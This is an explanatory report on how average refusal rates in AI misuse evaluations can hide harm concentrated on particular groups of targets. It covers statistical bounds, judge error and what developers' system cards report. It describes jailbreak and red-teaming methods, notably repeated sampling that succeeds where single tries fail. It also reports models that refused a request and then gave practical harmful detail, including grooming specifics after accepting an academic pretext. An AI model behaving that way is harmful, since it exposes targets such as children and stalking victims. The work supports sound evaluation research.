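# How average results in AI misuse evaluations can hide harm concentrated on particular groups

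## What misuse evaluations measure and whom misuse harms

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system helps someone who wants to harm others. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a model, and academics and government institutes run their own. The result is often a single percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. People use it to compare models and to argue about whether one is safe enough to release. But this percentage is an average over many kinds of requests that would harm different groups of people, so a model that refuses nearly all of them could still reliably help someone harm one small group.

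### How a misuse evaluation runs

Testers start with a set of harmful requests, often a few hundred, on subjects such as fraud, weapons, hate and sexual content. They send each request to the model, and a judge, either a person or another program, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The testers then calculate the share of answers labeled harmful.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. The two may not add up to 100 per cent, because a model may neither decline a harmful request nor give a useful answer. A model could achieve a perfect refusal rate by declining everything, so testers also send it harmless requests on sensitive subjects. For example, someone who wants to hide their address might ask how stalkers find addresses. Declining such a request counts as over-refusal.

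Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a full-scale example of how developers test for misuse (a system card is a developer's description of a model and its tests). Testers gave the model harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67 per cent of its answers through the programming interface, where it had no standing instructions, and in 99.53 per cent on claude.ai, the consumer site, where Anthropic's instructions steer it. It declined no harmless prompts from the same areas through the interface and 0.34 per cent of them on the site. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also pairs concern about harmful answers with concern about refusing harmless requests.

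The 94.67 per cent is an aggregate rate over all the requests, 1.67 points below the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers harshly, and a drugs charity might not consider that one harmful. Either way, nobody could have traced the gap to drug requests from the overall percentage.

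In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to get harmful output from a system, for example by presenting the request as fiction or building up to it over a long conversation. The compliance rate in these tests is called the attack success rate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't measure what a person could then do with it.

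Results also depend on which judge scores the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. It then ran eight automated judges from those papers on the same answers, which two models had given to 520 requests each under an attack that adds a machine-generated string of characters to the request. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated the first model more vulnerable, another the second, and the human labels (from a single annotator) put the two almost level. Some of this disagreement was error, as when a moderation filter flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. But a judge is also unlikely to count a kind of harm for which it has no label. The same filter has no category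 for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed were replies to misinformation requests.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks, each a fixed set of prompts with its own scoring method, and scored every prompt set with every method across 13 open models. Switching the scoring method changed the results more than switching the prompts did, though they call this finding suggestive because they tested so few models. In the most extreme case, one prompt set gave an unsafe rate of 97 per cent under its own scorer and about 12 per cent under another.

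They also checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order on each subject. The rankings agreed well for fraud and adult content, with average correlations of 0.84 and 0.85, but for hate, harassment and violence the average was 0.39. The analysis is exploratory, and it matched subjects by their labels alone. Still, a claim that one model is safer than another on harassment means little unless the reader knows which benchmark it is based on.

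### The user, the target and the bystander

When someone asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a former girlfriend, the person asking is the user. The former girlfriend is the target, the person the user aims the misuse at, and she may never have used the chatbot. Her children, who find the letter, are bystanders because they are harmed even though they had no part in the quarrel.

Incident reports suggest that when generative AI causes harm, it usually harms someone other than the user. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. Most arose from how people used the system, and most harmed someone other than the user. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority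 harmed the person dealing directly with the system.

The data come from databases of individual events that somebody noticed and submitted, so they cannot show how often anything happens. When a report left out the outcome, the coders assumed the worst case. The direction of the finding is more reliable than any exact share would be.

Developers already have terms for people who are affected by AI without using it. *Stronger Together* (2023) includes a model card (a short public description of a model) that lists direct users, indirect users and "others affected", who include people the model refers to and people exposed to its outputs. *AI Security Map* (2025) separates consumers of AI from non-consumers and identifies 13 kinds of harm to non-consumers, four of which involve privacy.

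Most testing still does not measure whom misuse harms. When a tester files the threatening letter under "harassment", the record includes the subject of the request and the verdict on the answer, but may include nothing about the woman who would receive the letter. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind review of more than 200 safety evaluations, found that most looked at the model's output in isolation and few covered malicious use. Yet the review holds that measuring harm includes measuring how it falls on different groups.

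A later review of 210 benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79 per cent relied wholly or mainly on pass-or-fail shares and that only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues list unequal harm to vulnerable populations among several well-documented problems that safety tests rarely cover, and they could place only five benchmarks in that entire group. None of these figures is a direct count of tests that label the target, but they make it unlikely that many exist.

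Misuse evaluations tend to report averages because they took their methods from performance testing. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), on the testing of systems that generate language, notes that performance tests usually look at the average case, for which a representative sample is enough, whereas safety depends on worst-case behaviour. An average works well enough for measuring how often a model translates correctly, but it is a poor way to find the requests on which safeguards fail, or the people they fail to protect.

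### Three sources of concentrated harm

Harm is concentrated when one group suffers far more of it per person than other groups do. This can happen because the group faces more attempts, because more of those attempts succeed, or because the consequences are worse.

A group can suffer more harm because more misuse attempts target it, as happens with non-consensual intimate imagery. This term covers sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, with or without AI. The sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok in early 2026 are a prominent case. Suppose an image generator refuses 95 per cent of requests to undress a photograph, whoever is in it, and nine in ten of those requests concern women. Nine in ten of the images it produces will then be of women, even though it refuses requests at the same rate for everyone.

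An ordinary test set cannot show this, because whoever writes the prompts decides how many there are of each kind. Yu and colleagues show how far test sets and real use can differ. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, they multiply the share of requests that were not refused by how common such requests are in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content, which made up 0.14 per cent of real use, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93 per cent. The refusal rates are only about ten points apart, but by these figures unrefused sexual requests would be roughly 130 times as common as unrefused hateful ones (the paper prints a smaller product for sexual content, which does not follow from its own numbers). Much of that sexual content may be fiction about nobody real, so the calculation does not by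 itself show who is harmed.

If the same number of misuse attempts succeeds more often against one group than another, the model protects that group less well. Suppose a hundred users ask for an abusive message about a member of one religious minority, and another hundred ask for the same about a member of a different minority. If the model complies once for the first minority and ten times for the second, the second receives ten times as much abuse. The aggregate compliance rate is 5.5 per cent, but the rates for the two groups are 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

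The same misuse can harm some people more than others, which is easiest to see with scams. A fraudster might use a chatbot to script a fake call from a bank's security department, then use it to take 3,000 pounds from each of two people. One earns the money back within a few months, while the other, who is eighty and lives on her savings, stops answering the phone. A compliance rate would count only the one script, and even a tally of successful frauds would count the two losses as equal.

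The three sources multiply, so a group that faces twice the attempts per person, twice the success rate and twice the damage from each success suffers eight times the harm per person. Measuring harm per person matters because groups differ so much in size. If 600 legislators in a country of 60 million people receive 1% of all the abuse, that share looks small, but it is a thousand times their share of the population. Misuse evaluations nearly always calculate rates per prompt rather than per person.

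### What counts as a group

Some of the groups on which harm can concentrate are demographic, such as women or older people. Others are defined by their situation. Politicians and journalists are exposed because of their work, and an abuser's former partner, classmates or colleagues are exposed because he knows them. A third kind of group shares a vulnerability that makes the same act do more damage. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of such vulnerabilities that includes isolation, chronic illness, low income or high debt, and poor technical literacy, and it treats a person as highly vulnerable when several of these compound. The three kinds of group overlap. An old man who lives alone and has a heart condition, for example, belongs to both a demographic group and a vulnerable one.

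The target's identity is the easiest trait to test for, because a tester can write "a woman" or "a Muslim" into a prompt, change the word and compare the answers. A tester can also include the target's relationship to the user ("my ex-wife"), though a careful misuser would leave it out. Vulnerability is harder to test for because it often appears nowhere in the exchange. A fraudster who asks for a convincing message from a bank may have no particular victim in mind. He sends it to a hundred thousand numbers and learns who is isolated or confused from who replies, which no change to the wording of a test prompt would reveal. *AI Security Map* observes that the effects of misuse tend to spread when the misuser achieves the objective, which can be well after the model has responded.

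### How this differs from bias towards users

Harm to the targets of misuse is a separate problem from the more familiar one of whether AI treats its own users fairly. Kempermann and colleagues studied a question of the familiar kind by having a language model score the safety of advice on health and money from three leading chatbots. Without any information about the user, the model gave the advice about 5 out of 7. Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it gave the same advice about 3. The researchers did not validate these scores against human experts on any scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction held for all three chatbots and both subjects. The person at risk in that study is the user, who can at least mention her debts or her illness in the conversation. The target of a misuse has no such chance, because the chatbot's only information about her comes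 from the person who means her harm.

Tests of demographic bias leave the same gap. Anthropic's card reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. The benchmark checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. A model could get a perfect score on that test and still write threats against women more readily than against men.

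### The question in testable parts

The suspicion that averages hide concentrated harm breaks down into four claims, and each could be true while the others are false. One is that published misuse evaluations give only aggregate rates, and that none is disaggregated (reported separately for different groups of targets). Anyone can check this by reading the evaluations. Another is that when two requests are identical except for the target, models refuse one more often. Testing this takes a controlled experiment, and a finding of equal refusal would rule out only one of the three sources of concentration.

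Evidence on whether real harm falls unequally has to come from outside the laboratory, from deployed systems and the people targeted. Reporting results by group may or may not change a developer's decisions. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a model. If the version with the better average also complies less often with harmful requests against every group checked, breaking down the results would cost money without changing the choice. But if that version allows more abuse of a particular group, the developer has a reason to hold it back that the average alone would not reveal.

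## How a low average rate can hide a high rate for one group

Of two versions of a model, the one with the better average can be worse for a particular group, even if the testers made no mistakes. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when this will happen and when it cannot.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose testers sort the harmful prompts in a test set by the group each one targets, and put the prompts aimed at nobody in particular into a group of their own. Then:

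aggregate rate = sum over all groups of (share of test prompts × compliance rate)

A group targeted in 2 per cent of the prompts has 2 per cent of the weight in the average. If a model went from refusing every request to harm that group to fulfilling half of them, its aggregate rate would rise by one percentage point.

This problem predates chatbots. Burnell (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

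Giving every prompt the same weight makes sense if the prompts are a random sample of what people ask. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmark prompts generally are not. When they reweighted the prompts in well-known tests of reasoning, common sense and summarising, scores shifted by as much as 10 per cent and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. Those tests measured ability, so the shift may be a different size in misuse evaluations, but the average is a weighted sum in both.

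### From compliance to harm per person

A compliance rate is not yet an amount of harm. For that, two more quantities are needed, and a third to make groups of different sizes comparable:

harm to a group = attempts against it × compliance rate × harm per success

harm per person = harm to the group ÷ number of people in it

People who model the risks of AI misuse already use the first of these formulas for whole categories of attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the expected number of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) further splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per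 year. Applying the formula to groups only requires giving each group its own value for every term.

A benchmark measures only one of these terms, the compliance rate, and it gives the rate for a particular group only if the testers recorded who the targets were. The number of attempts has to come from records of real use, the harm per success from victims, and the size of the group from a census or similar source. Clymer and colleagues propose a model in which experts estimate both the number of attempts and the damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also relies on experts to translate benchmark scores into risk.

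Even the compliance rate doesn't exactly fit the formula, because a test counts any answer the judge labels harmful as a success, while Clymer and colleagues count a success only when the misuser has caused the damage. A benchmark's compliance rate can therefore be used in the formula only if the harm is averaged over all harmful answers, including the many that lead to no damage.

### Two models whose order reverses

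In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 harmful prompts, 9,800 are general and 200 are aimed at one group. Model X fulfils 49 of the general prompts (0.5 per cent) and 51 of the prompts aimed at the group (25.5 per cent), so its aggregate rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. Model Y fulfils 2 per cent of both kinds, so its aggregate rate is 2 per cent and X looks twice as safe.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of real attempts target the group, instead of the 2 per cent in the test set. X's rate in real use is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 25.5 = 3.0 per cent. Y's rate is still 2 per cent, so the ranking has reversed. If *s* is the share of real attempts aimed at the group, X's rate in per cent is 0.5 + 25*s*, which equals Y's when *s* is 0.06, or 6 per cent.

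| Share of real attempts aimed at the group | Model X | Model Y | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (as in the test set) | 1.0% | 2.0% | X |
| 6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | equal |
| 10% | 3.0% | 2.0% | Y |
| 25% | 6.75% | 2.0% | Y |

An attempt against a member of the group is almost 13 times as likely to succeed with X as with Y, so Y is the better model for the group in every row. X is better for everyone else, because attempts against them are four times as likely to succeed with Y. When the group's share is below 6 per cent, a developer who chooses X therefore reduces the total number of successful attempts but increases the number against the group. Whether that is the better choice depends on how one weights harms by who suffers them.

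The difference per person can be even larger than the difference per attempt. In a hypothetical population of a million people, 20,000 belong to the group, and 10,000 of 100,000 attempts are against them. With Model X, 2,550 of the attempts against the group succeed, as do 450 of the 90,000 against people outside it. That is nearly 13 successes per hundred people in the group and about 0.05 per hundred outside it, a ratio of roughly 280 to 1. The ratio is this high because members of the group face about 5.4 times as many attempts per person and each attempt is 51 times as likely to succeed. With Model Y, the ratio would be only 5.4 to 1.

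A reversal like this requires one model to be safer for some groups and the other to be safer for the rest. If Y had a lower rate than X for every group, no change in the mix could put X ahead. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, sorted attacks into five types. One type produced the most failures in every model, from 28 per cent for GPT-4o to 66 per cent for Mistral Large 3, but the models ranked in mostly the same order within each type. These were types of attack, not groups of victims, so the finding is only a reason not to assume that reversals are common. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single model's resistance can differ by up to 42 per cent depending on the group targeted, so a gap as wide as Model X's is plausible.

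### How much a clean result rules out

The obvious remedy is to report the group's rate separately, but the group may have very few prompts. Suppose a test set has 20 prompts aimed at a group and the model refuses them all. If the true compliance rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all fail is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

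upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model helps with none of 20 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of helping is about 14 per cent. If it helps with none of 200, the bound is about 1.5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answers. A model that helps with one in twenty requests to abuse the group would pass the 20-prompt test more than a third of the time. A large test set doesn't help if few of its prompts concern the group. No successes in 520 prompts puts the overall rate below 0.57 per cent, but if only 20 of those prompts concern the group, the bound for the group is still about 14 per cent.

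The usual error bars are misleading here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula gives an error of exactly zero when every result is the same, so 20 refusals out of 20 would look like certainty. They recommend other intervals that are just as easy to compute. One of them, which assumes at the start that every rate is equally likely, gives an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the rate of non-refusals after 20 refusals out of 20.

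Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts testers need to detect rare harms. If a model's true harm rate is 1 per cent, they need 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5 per cent. They need 2,995 if the rate is 0.1 per cent and 29,956 if it is 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 59 per cent chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

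Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds that the rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. Below some rate, no practical number of prompts is enough, and Kaur argues that developers should then look for a different kind of evidence instead of a bigger benchmark.

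Comparing two rates takes more prompts than putting a bound on one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to two groups tested on one model, so a test set covering ten groups would need nearly 37,000 prompts to find differences that small. Large differences are much easier to find. If Model X's true rate of complying with requests against the group is 25.5 per cent, even 20 prompts would have a 99.7 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

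All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, meaning that the result on one gives no extra information about the result on another. Kaur acknowledges that real test sets are not built that way, because their writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a template, it will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

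design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent prompts that would provide the same precision. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 200 prompts are about as precise as 59 independent ones.

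How far the assumption fails depends on the test set. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 school maths problems from a benchmark and measured how much a model's score varied. When the problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, compared with about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project.

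Neither of those benchmarks concerns misuse, but their correlations give a range to try on the earlier example. Suppose the 200 clean prompts about a group came from ten templates. In a standard model for clustered yes-or-no results, the upper bound rises from 1.5 per cent to about 2.7 per cent if the correlation between prompts from the same template is 0.1. If the correlation is as high as in the maths problems, the bound is about 14 per cent, about the same as for 20 independent prompts. That is probably an extreme case, partly because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which raises the correlation. Still, a tester learns less about the group from 200 prompts made by rewording ten than from 200 independent prompts.

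The same difficulty is greater in manual red-teaming. When an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages are not independent.

### One abuser, many attempts

A compliance rate usually describes a single request. Somebody who wants a fake nude of any celebrity may give up after a refusal, but a man obsessed with his former wife can try again every evening. If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*K*, or 63 per cent over 100 tries. This figure matters more to the woman than the rate per try, since one convincing image may be enough to harm her. If the developer cut the rate per try to 0.1 per cent, her risk over 100 tries would fall to about 10 per cent.

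The chance that repeated attempts will succeed also depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the 1 per cent is an average over 100 possible wordings, one of which always works while the others never do. A man who repeats a single wording then has a 1 per cent chance of success, however many times he tries. If he picks a new wording at random each time, he has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 tries. The average rate is the same in all these cases, so a tester cannot use it alone to judge how well the model would hold up against a persistent abuser.

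*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in real models. The researchers sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, an older open model, and drew 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 settings that control how random the answers are. Across most settings, a single try produced a harmful answer about 20 per cent of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 49 answers was harmful rose as the answers became more random. The added randomness made some prompts less likely to work, but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over repeated tries.

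A second experiment used 160 prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), giving each prompt to one Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one answer was harmful for 83 per cent of the prompts. The earlier study had reported 31 per cent for a single plain request and 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating a plain request seems to have achieved most of what the best jailbreak did.

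*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem at the scale of a whole deployment. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if the query did not produce one on the first try. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from the ten highest in a small test. It predicted the risk from 90,000 queries using only 900, and 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so a developer who wanted a forecast for one group would need a realistic set of queries about that group.

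Developers can also limit how many times a user can try. Clymer and colleagues describe safeguards that include suspending and then banning users who keep making suspicious requests, and identity checks that make it hard to open new accounts. A model with a 1 per cent compliance rate and strict bans might protect the former wife better than one with a 0.5 per cent rate and no limit on tries.

When testers draw several answers per prompt, readers need to know whether the rate counts prompts or individual answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Testers drew five answers to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts (1.2 per cent) the model produced an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers scored this way, so readers cannot calculate the chance that a single request would produce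 a harmful answer.

### Prompts that differ in more than their target

Even testers who have separate rates for each group can draw the wrong conclusion. A group may seem better protected only because the prompts about it are more blatant, and so easier for the model to recognise and refuse. In the invented example below, the test set has 100 prompts about each of two groups. The model is more likely to help with abuse of group A than of group B, whether the prompt is blatant or subtle, yet group A has the lower overall rate.

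| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant prompts in the test set | 80 | 20 |
| Subtle prompts in the test set | 20 | 80 |
| Compliance with blatant prompts | 2% | 1% |
| Compliance with subtle prompts | 30% | 20% |
| Overall compliance rate | 7.6% | 16.2% |
| Rate if both groups had an equal mix | 16% | 10.5% |

The last row applies the same mix of prompts to both groups. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use a correction of this kind for refusal rates on test sets that contain both toxic and benign prompts. Their formula for a group *C* is:

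adjusted refusal rate = P(refusal | *C*, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | *C*, benign) × P(benign)

The first factor in each product is the model's refusal rate for prompts of that type about the group. The second is that type's share of the whole test set, which is the same for every group. The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap is the observed rate minus the adjusted rate.

The gap measures how much the mix of prompts has distorted a group's observed rate, although the paper's table of results labels a positive gap as over-protection. A group whose prompts match the overall mix has a gap of zero, however often the model refuses requests about it. Comparing the adjusted rates themselves shows which group a model protects better. In that table the correction was small, at most 1.2 percentage points for any group.

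The correction also covers only the split between toxic and benign prompts. Every prompt in a misuse evaluation is supposed to be harmful, so this version of the formula would change nothing. Testers would instead need to label each prompt by how blatant it is, and perhaps by what it asks for, and then sum over those categories.

The label "harmful" can cover very different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts classed in the earlier jailbreak study as political activity forbidden by OpenAI. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. If the prompts about one group included many requests like these, the model's compliance rate for that group would look alarming even though the model was doing nothing wrong.

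Testers can avoid much of this by using the same prompts for every group and changing only the name. But as Al Hasan and Biswas note, identical words can do very different amounts of harm depending on whom they are about.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. To define that probability, testers have to decide what counts as success, what mix of goals attackers have, and what conditions they work under.

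Comparing two rates is sound if two requirements hold. The first, called conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, and similar mismatches happen in red-teaming. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89 per cent, against 31 per cent for an established one. But the new method got 392 answers per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the older method got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a prompt with a 1 per cent chance per try would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

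The attackers' mix of goals also includes whom they target, although the paper does not develop this case. The rates of 1.0 and 2.0 per cent for Models X and Y are a fair comparison if 2 per cent of attempts target the group, but they are not evidence of how the models would compare if 10 per cent did.

The second requirement, measurement validity, is that the test accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure. Unrepresentative prompts can violate it, and so can a judge that makes different mistakes on different models:

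expected measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers. The measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more harm on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model.

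The same formula applies to groups. Suppose a model complies with 10 per cent of requests to abuse each of two minorities, and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers. Suppose also that the judge catches 90 per cent of the abuse against the first minority but only half of the abuse against the second, because it misses coded insults. The measured rates will be 9.9 and 5.9 per cent, and the second minority will seem better protected. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so testers would need people who know the insults to check a sample of answers for each group.

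None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester finds a reliable way to make a model write threats against a particular minority, the developer has a flaw to fix, whatever the rate is.

### When the average is enough

The aggregate compliance rate is enough to compare two models if each model's rate is the same for every group and a success does equal harm whoever the target is. Any mix of prompts across groups would then give the same result. The average still would not show which group suffers most, because some groups may face far more attempts than others.

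The average is also enough to compare total harm if the test mix matches the mix of real attempts and all successes are equally severe. If a tenth of the test prompts had concerned the targeted group, Model X would have scored 3.0 per cent and the ranking would have been right. A matching mix is not enough when severity differs. If each success against the group does three times as much harm as any other, X and Y cause equal harm when about 2 per cent of attempts target the group, rather than 6 per cent. That is roughly the group's share of the original test set.

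It is hard to know whether the mix of prompts in a test matches real attempts at misuse. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a misuse benchmark should resemble misusers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests. Developers have records of what users ask, but a request for a threatening letter may not mention who will receive it.

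## What published evaluations break down by target

Anthropic and OpenAI both report some results by kind of harm as well as averages, and Anthropic reports separately on the abuse of children. It is much harder to find out whether a model that refuses most hateful requests does so equally often for every group those requests attack.

### Splitting by harm and splitting by target

An evaluation can give a separate rate for each category of harm, such as fraud, hate or child sexual abuse. Within a category, it can also give a rate for each group that the requests target.

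A category's overall compliance rate is sometimes enough without a breakdown by target. The target of child sexual abuse is always a child, so the rate for that category already measures how well a model protects children from it. If nearly all requests for fake nudes are about women, the rate for non-consensual intimate imagery is close to a rate for women.

Hate is different because the category covers hate against any group. Its rate is itself an average, so it can hide a poorly protected group just as the overall rate can.

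With fraud, testers often have no target to record, but they could split the category by type of scam instead. A fake call from a grandson in trouble mostly targets older people, and a fake job offer targets people looking for work, so separate rates for the two would give some idea of who is exposed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The table shows which groups Anthropic and OpenAI report on separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both date from September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor two months later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI presents its scores as a guide to how its models compare, so its rows compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

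| Test | Harms covered | Group reported separately | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single messages | 16 policy areas, pooled | None | 94.67% harmless on the programming interface, 99.53% on the consumer site |
| Anthropic: single messages on child safety | Abuse and exploitation of children | Children, as targets | 99.90% harmless on the interface, 99.98% on the site |
| Anthropic: long conversations on child safety | Abuse and exploitation of children | Children, as targets | 84% appropriate on the interface, 100% on the site |
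| Anthropic: building tools for sexual imagery | Child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate imagery | None; children and adults together | No rate; "a small number" of answers gave some technical help |
| OpenAI: hard conversations from real use | Several safety categories | None described | As good as Sol or better |
| OpenAI: requests that include an image | Several, including hate | None described | Generally better; a fall on hate was not statistically significant |
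| OpenAI: agents asked to do harmful things | Several, including fraud | None described | Better |
| OpenAI: tests for under-18s | Six categories | Under-18s, as users | Better in all six |

Separate results for child safety show a drop in long conversations that the pooled rate hides. On single messages, Fable 5.1 did far better for children than its overall rate would suggest, but in long conversations on the interface it behaved appropriately throughout only 84 per cent of the time. Anthropic explains that the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for the questions and then gave specifics about grooming tactics. The company argues that these answers would not meaningfully help an abuser because protective literature contains the same detail. The two figures come from different scoring methods, so the size of the drop is not exact.

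Published evaluations include much less information on sexual imagery of adults. Claude produces only text and cannot make a fake nude, so Anthropic tested whether it would help a user build, automate or scale a system for making or distributing such images. The company combined its results for adults and children and gave no figures, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures concerned adults. A low failure rate would also be less reassuring than in most tests, since one working tool could produce images of thousands of women.

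For long conversations, Anthropic also charts a rate for each risk area. Without standing instructions, the new model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The tracking and surveillance category could cover both a stalked former partner and an exiled dissident, and the chart doesn't show which of them has become less safe. Readers also can't use the chart to find the area where the model protects people worst, because Anthropic grades each area against its own rubric and warns against comparing scores between areas.

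Anthropic's new test of influence operations comes closer to a breakdown by target. Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios, covering abuses such as profiling dissidents and activists, and generated ten conversations for each. It charts one rate for all 160 conversations. A rate for a single scenario would be very rough anyway, because even if the model behaved well in all ten conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be 26 per cent.

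OpenAI builds its main test from difficult conversations with real users. For each category, it reports the share in which the model's answer and actions stayed within OpenAI's safety policies. Because OpenAI picked cases that its existing models had handled badly, the error rates do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The conversations include whatever users said about the people they had in mind, so sorting them by target could still reveal which targets a model protects less well. OpenAI's description of the test does not mention doing this.

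The harder tests cover fewer kinds of harm. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so it doesn't test how well safeguards against fraud or sexual imagery withstand the same attacks. In a second jailbreak test, the model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts. Few evaluations use this measure, though it is the right one for someone whose abuser keeps trying. OpenAI reports the results by number of attempts, not by who would be harmed if an attempt succeeded.

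Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (both October 2026), use the same headings for challenging prompts, users under 18 and images.

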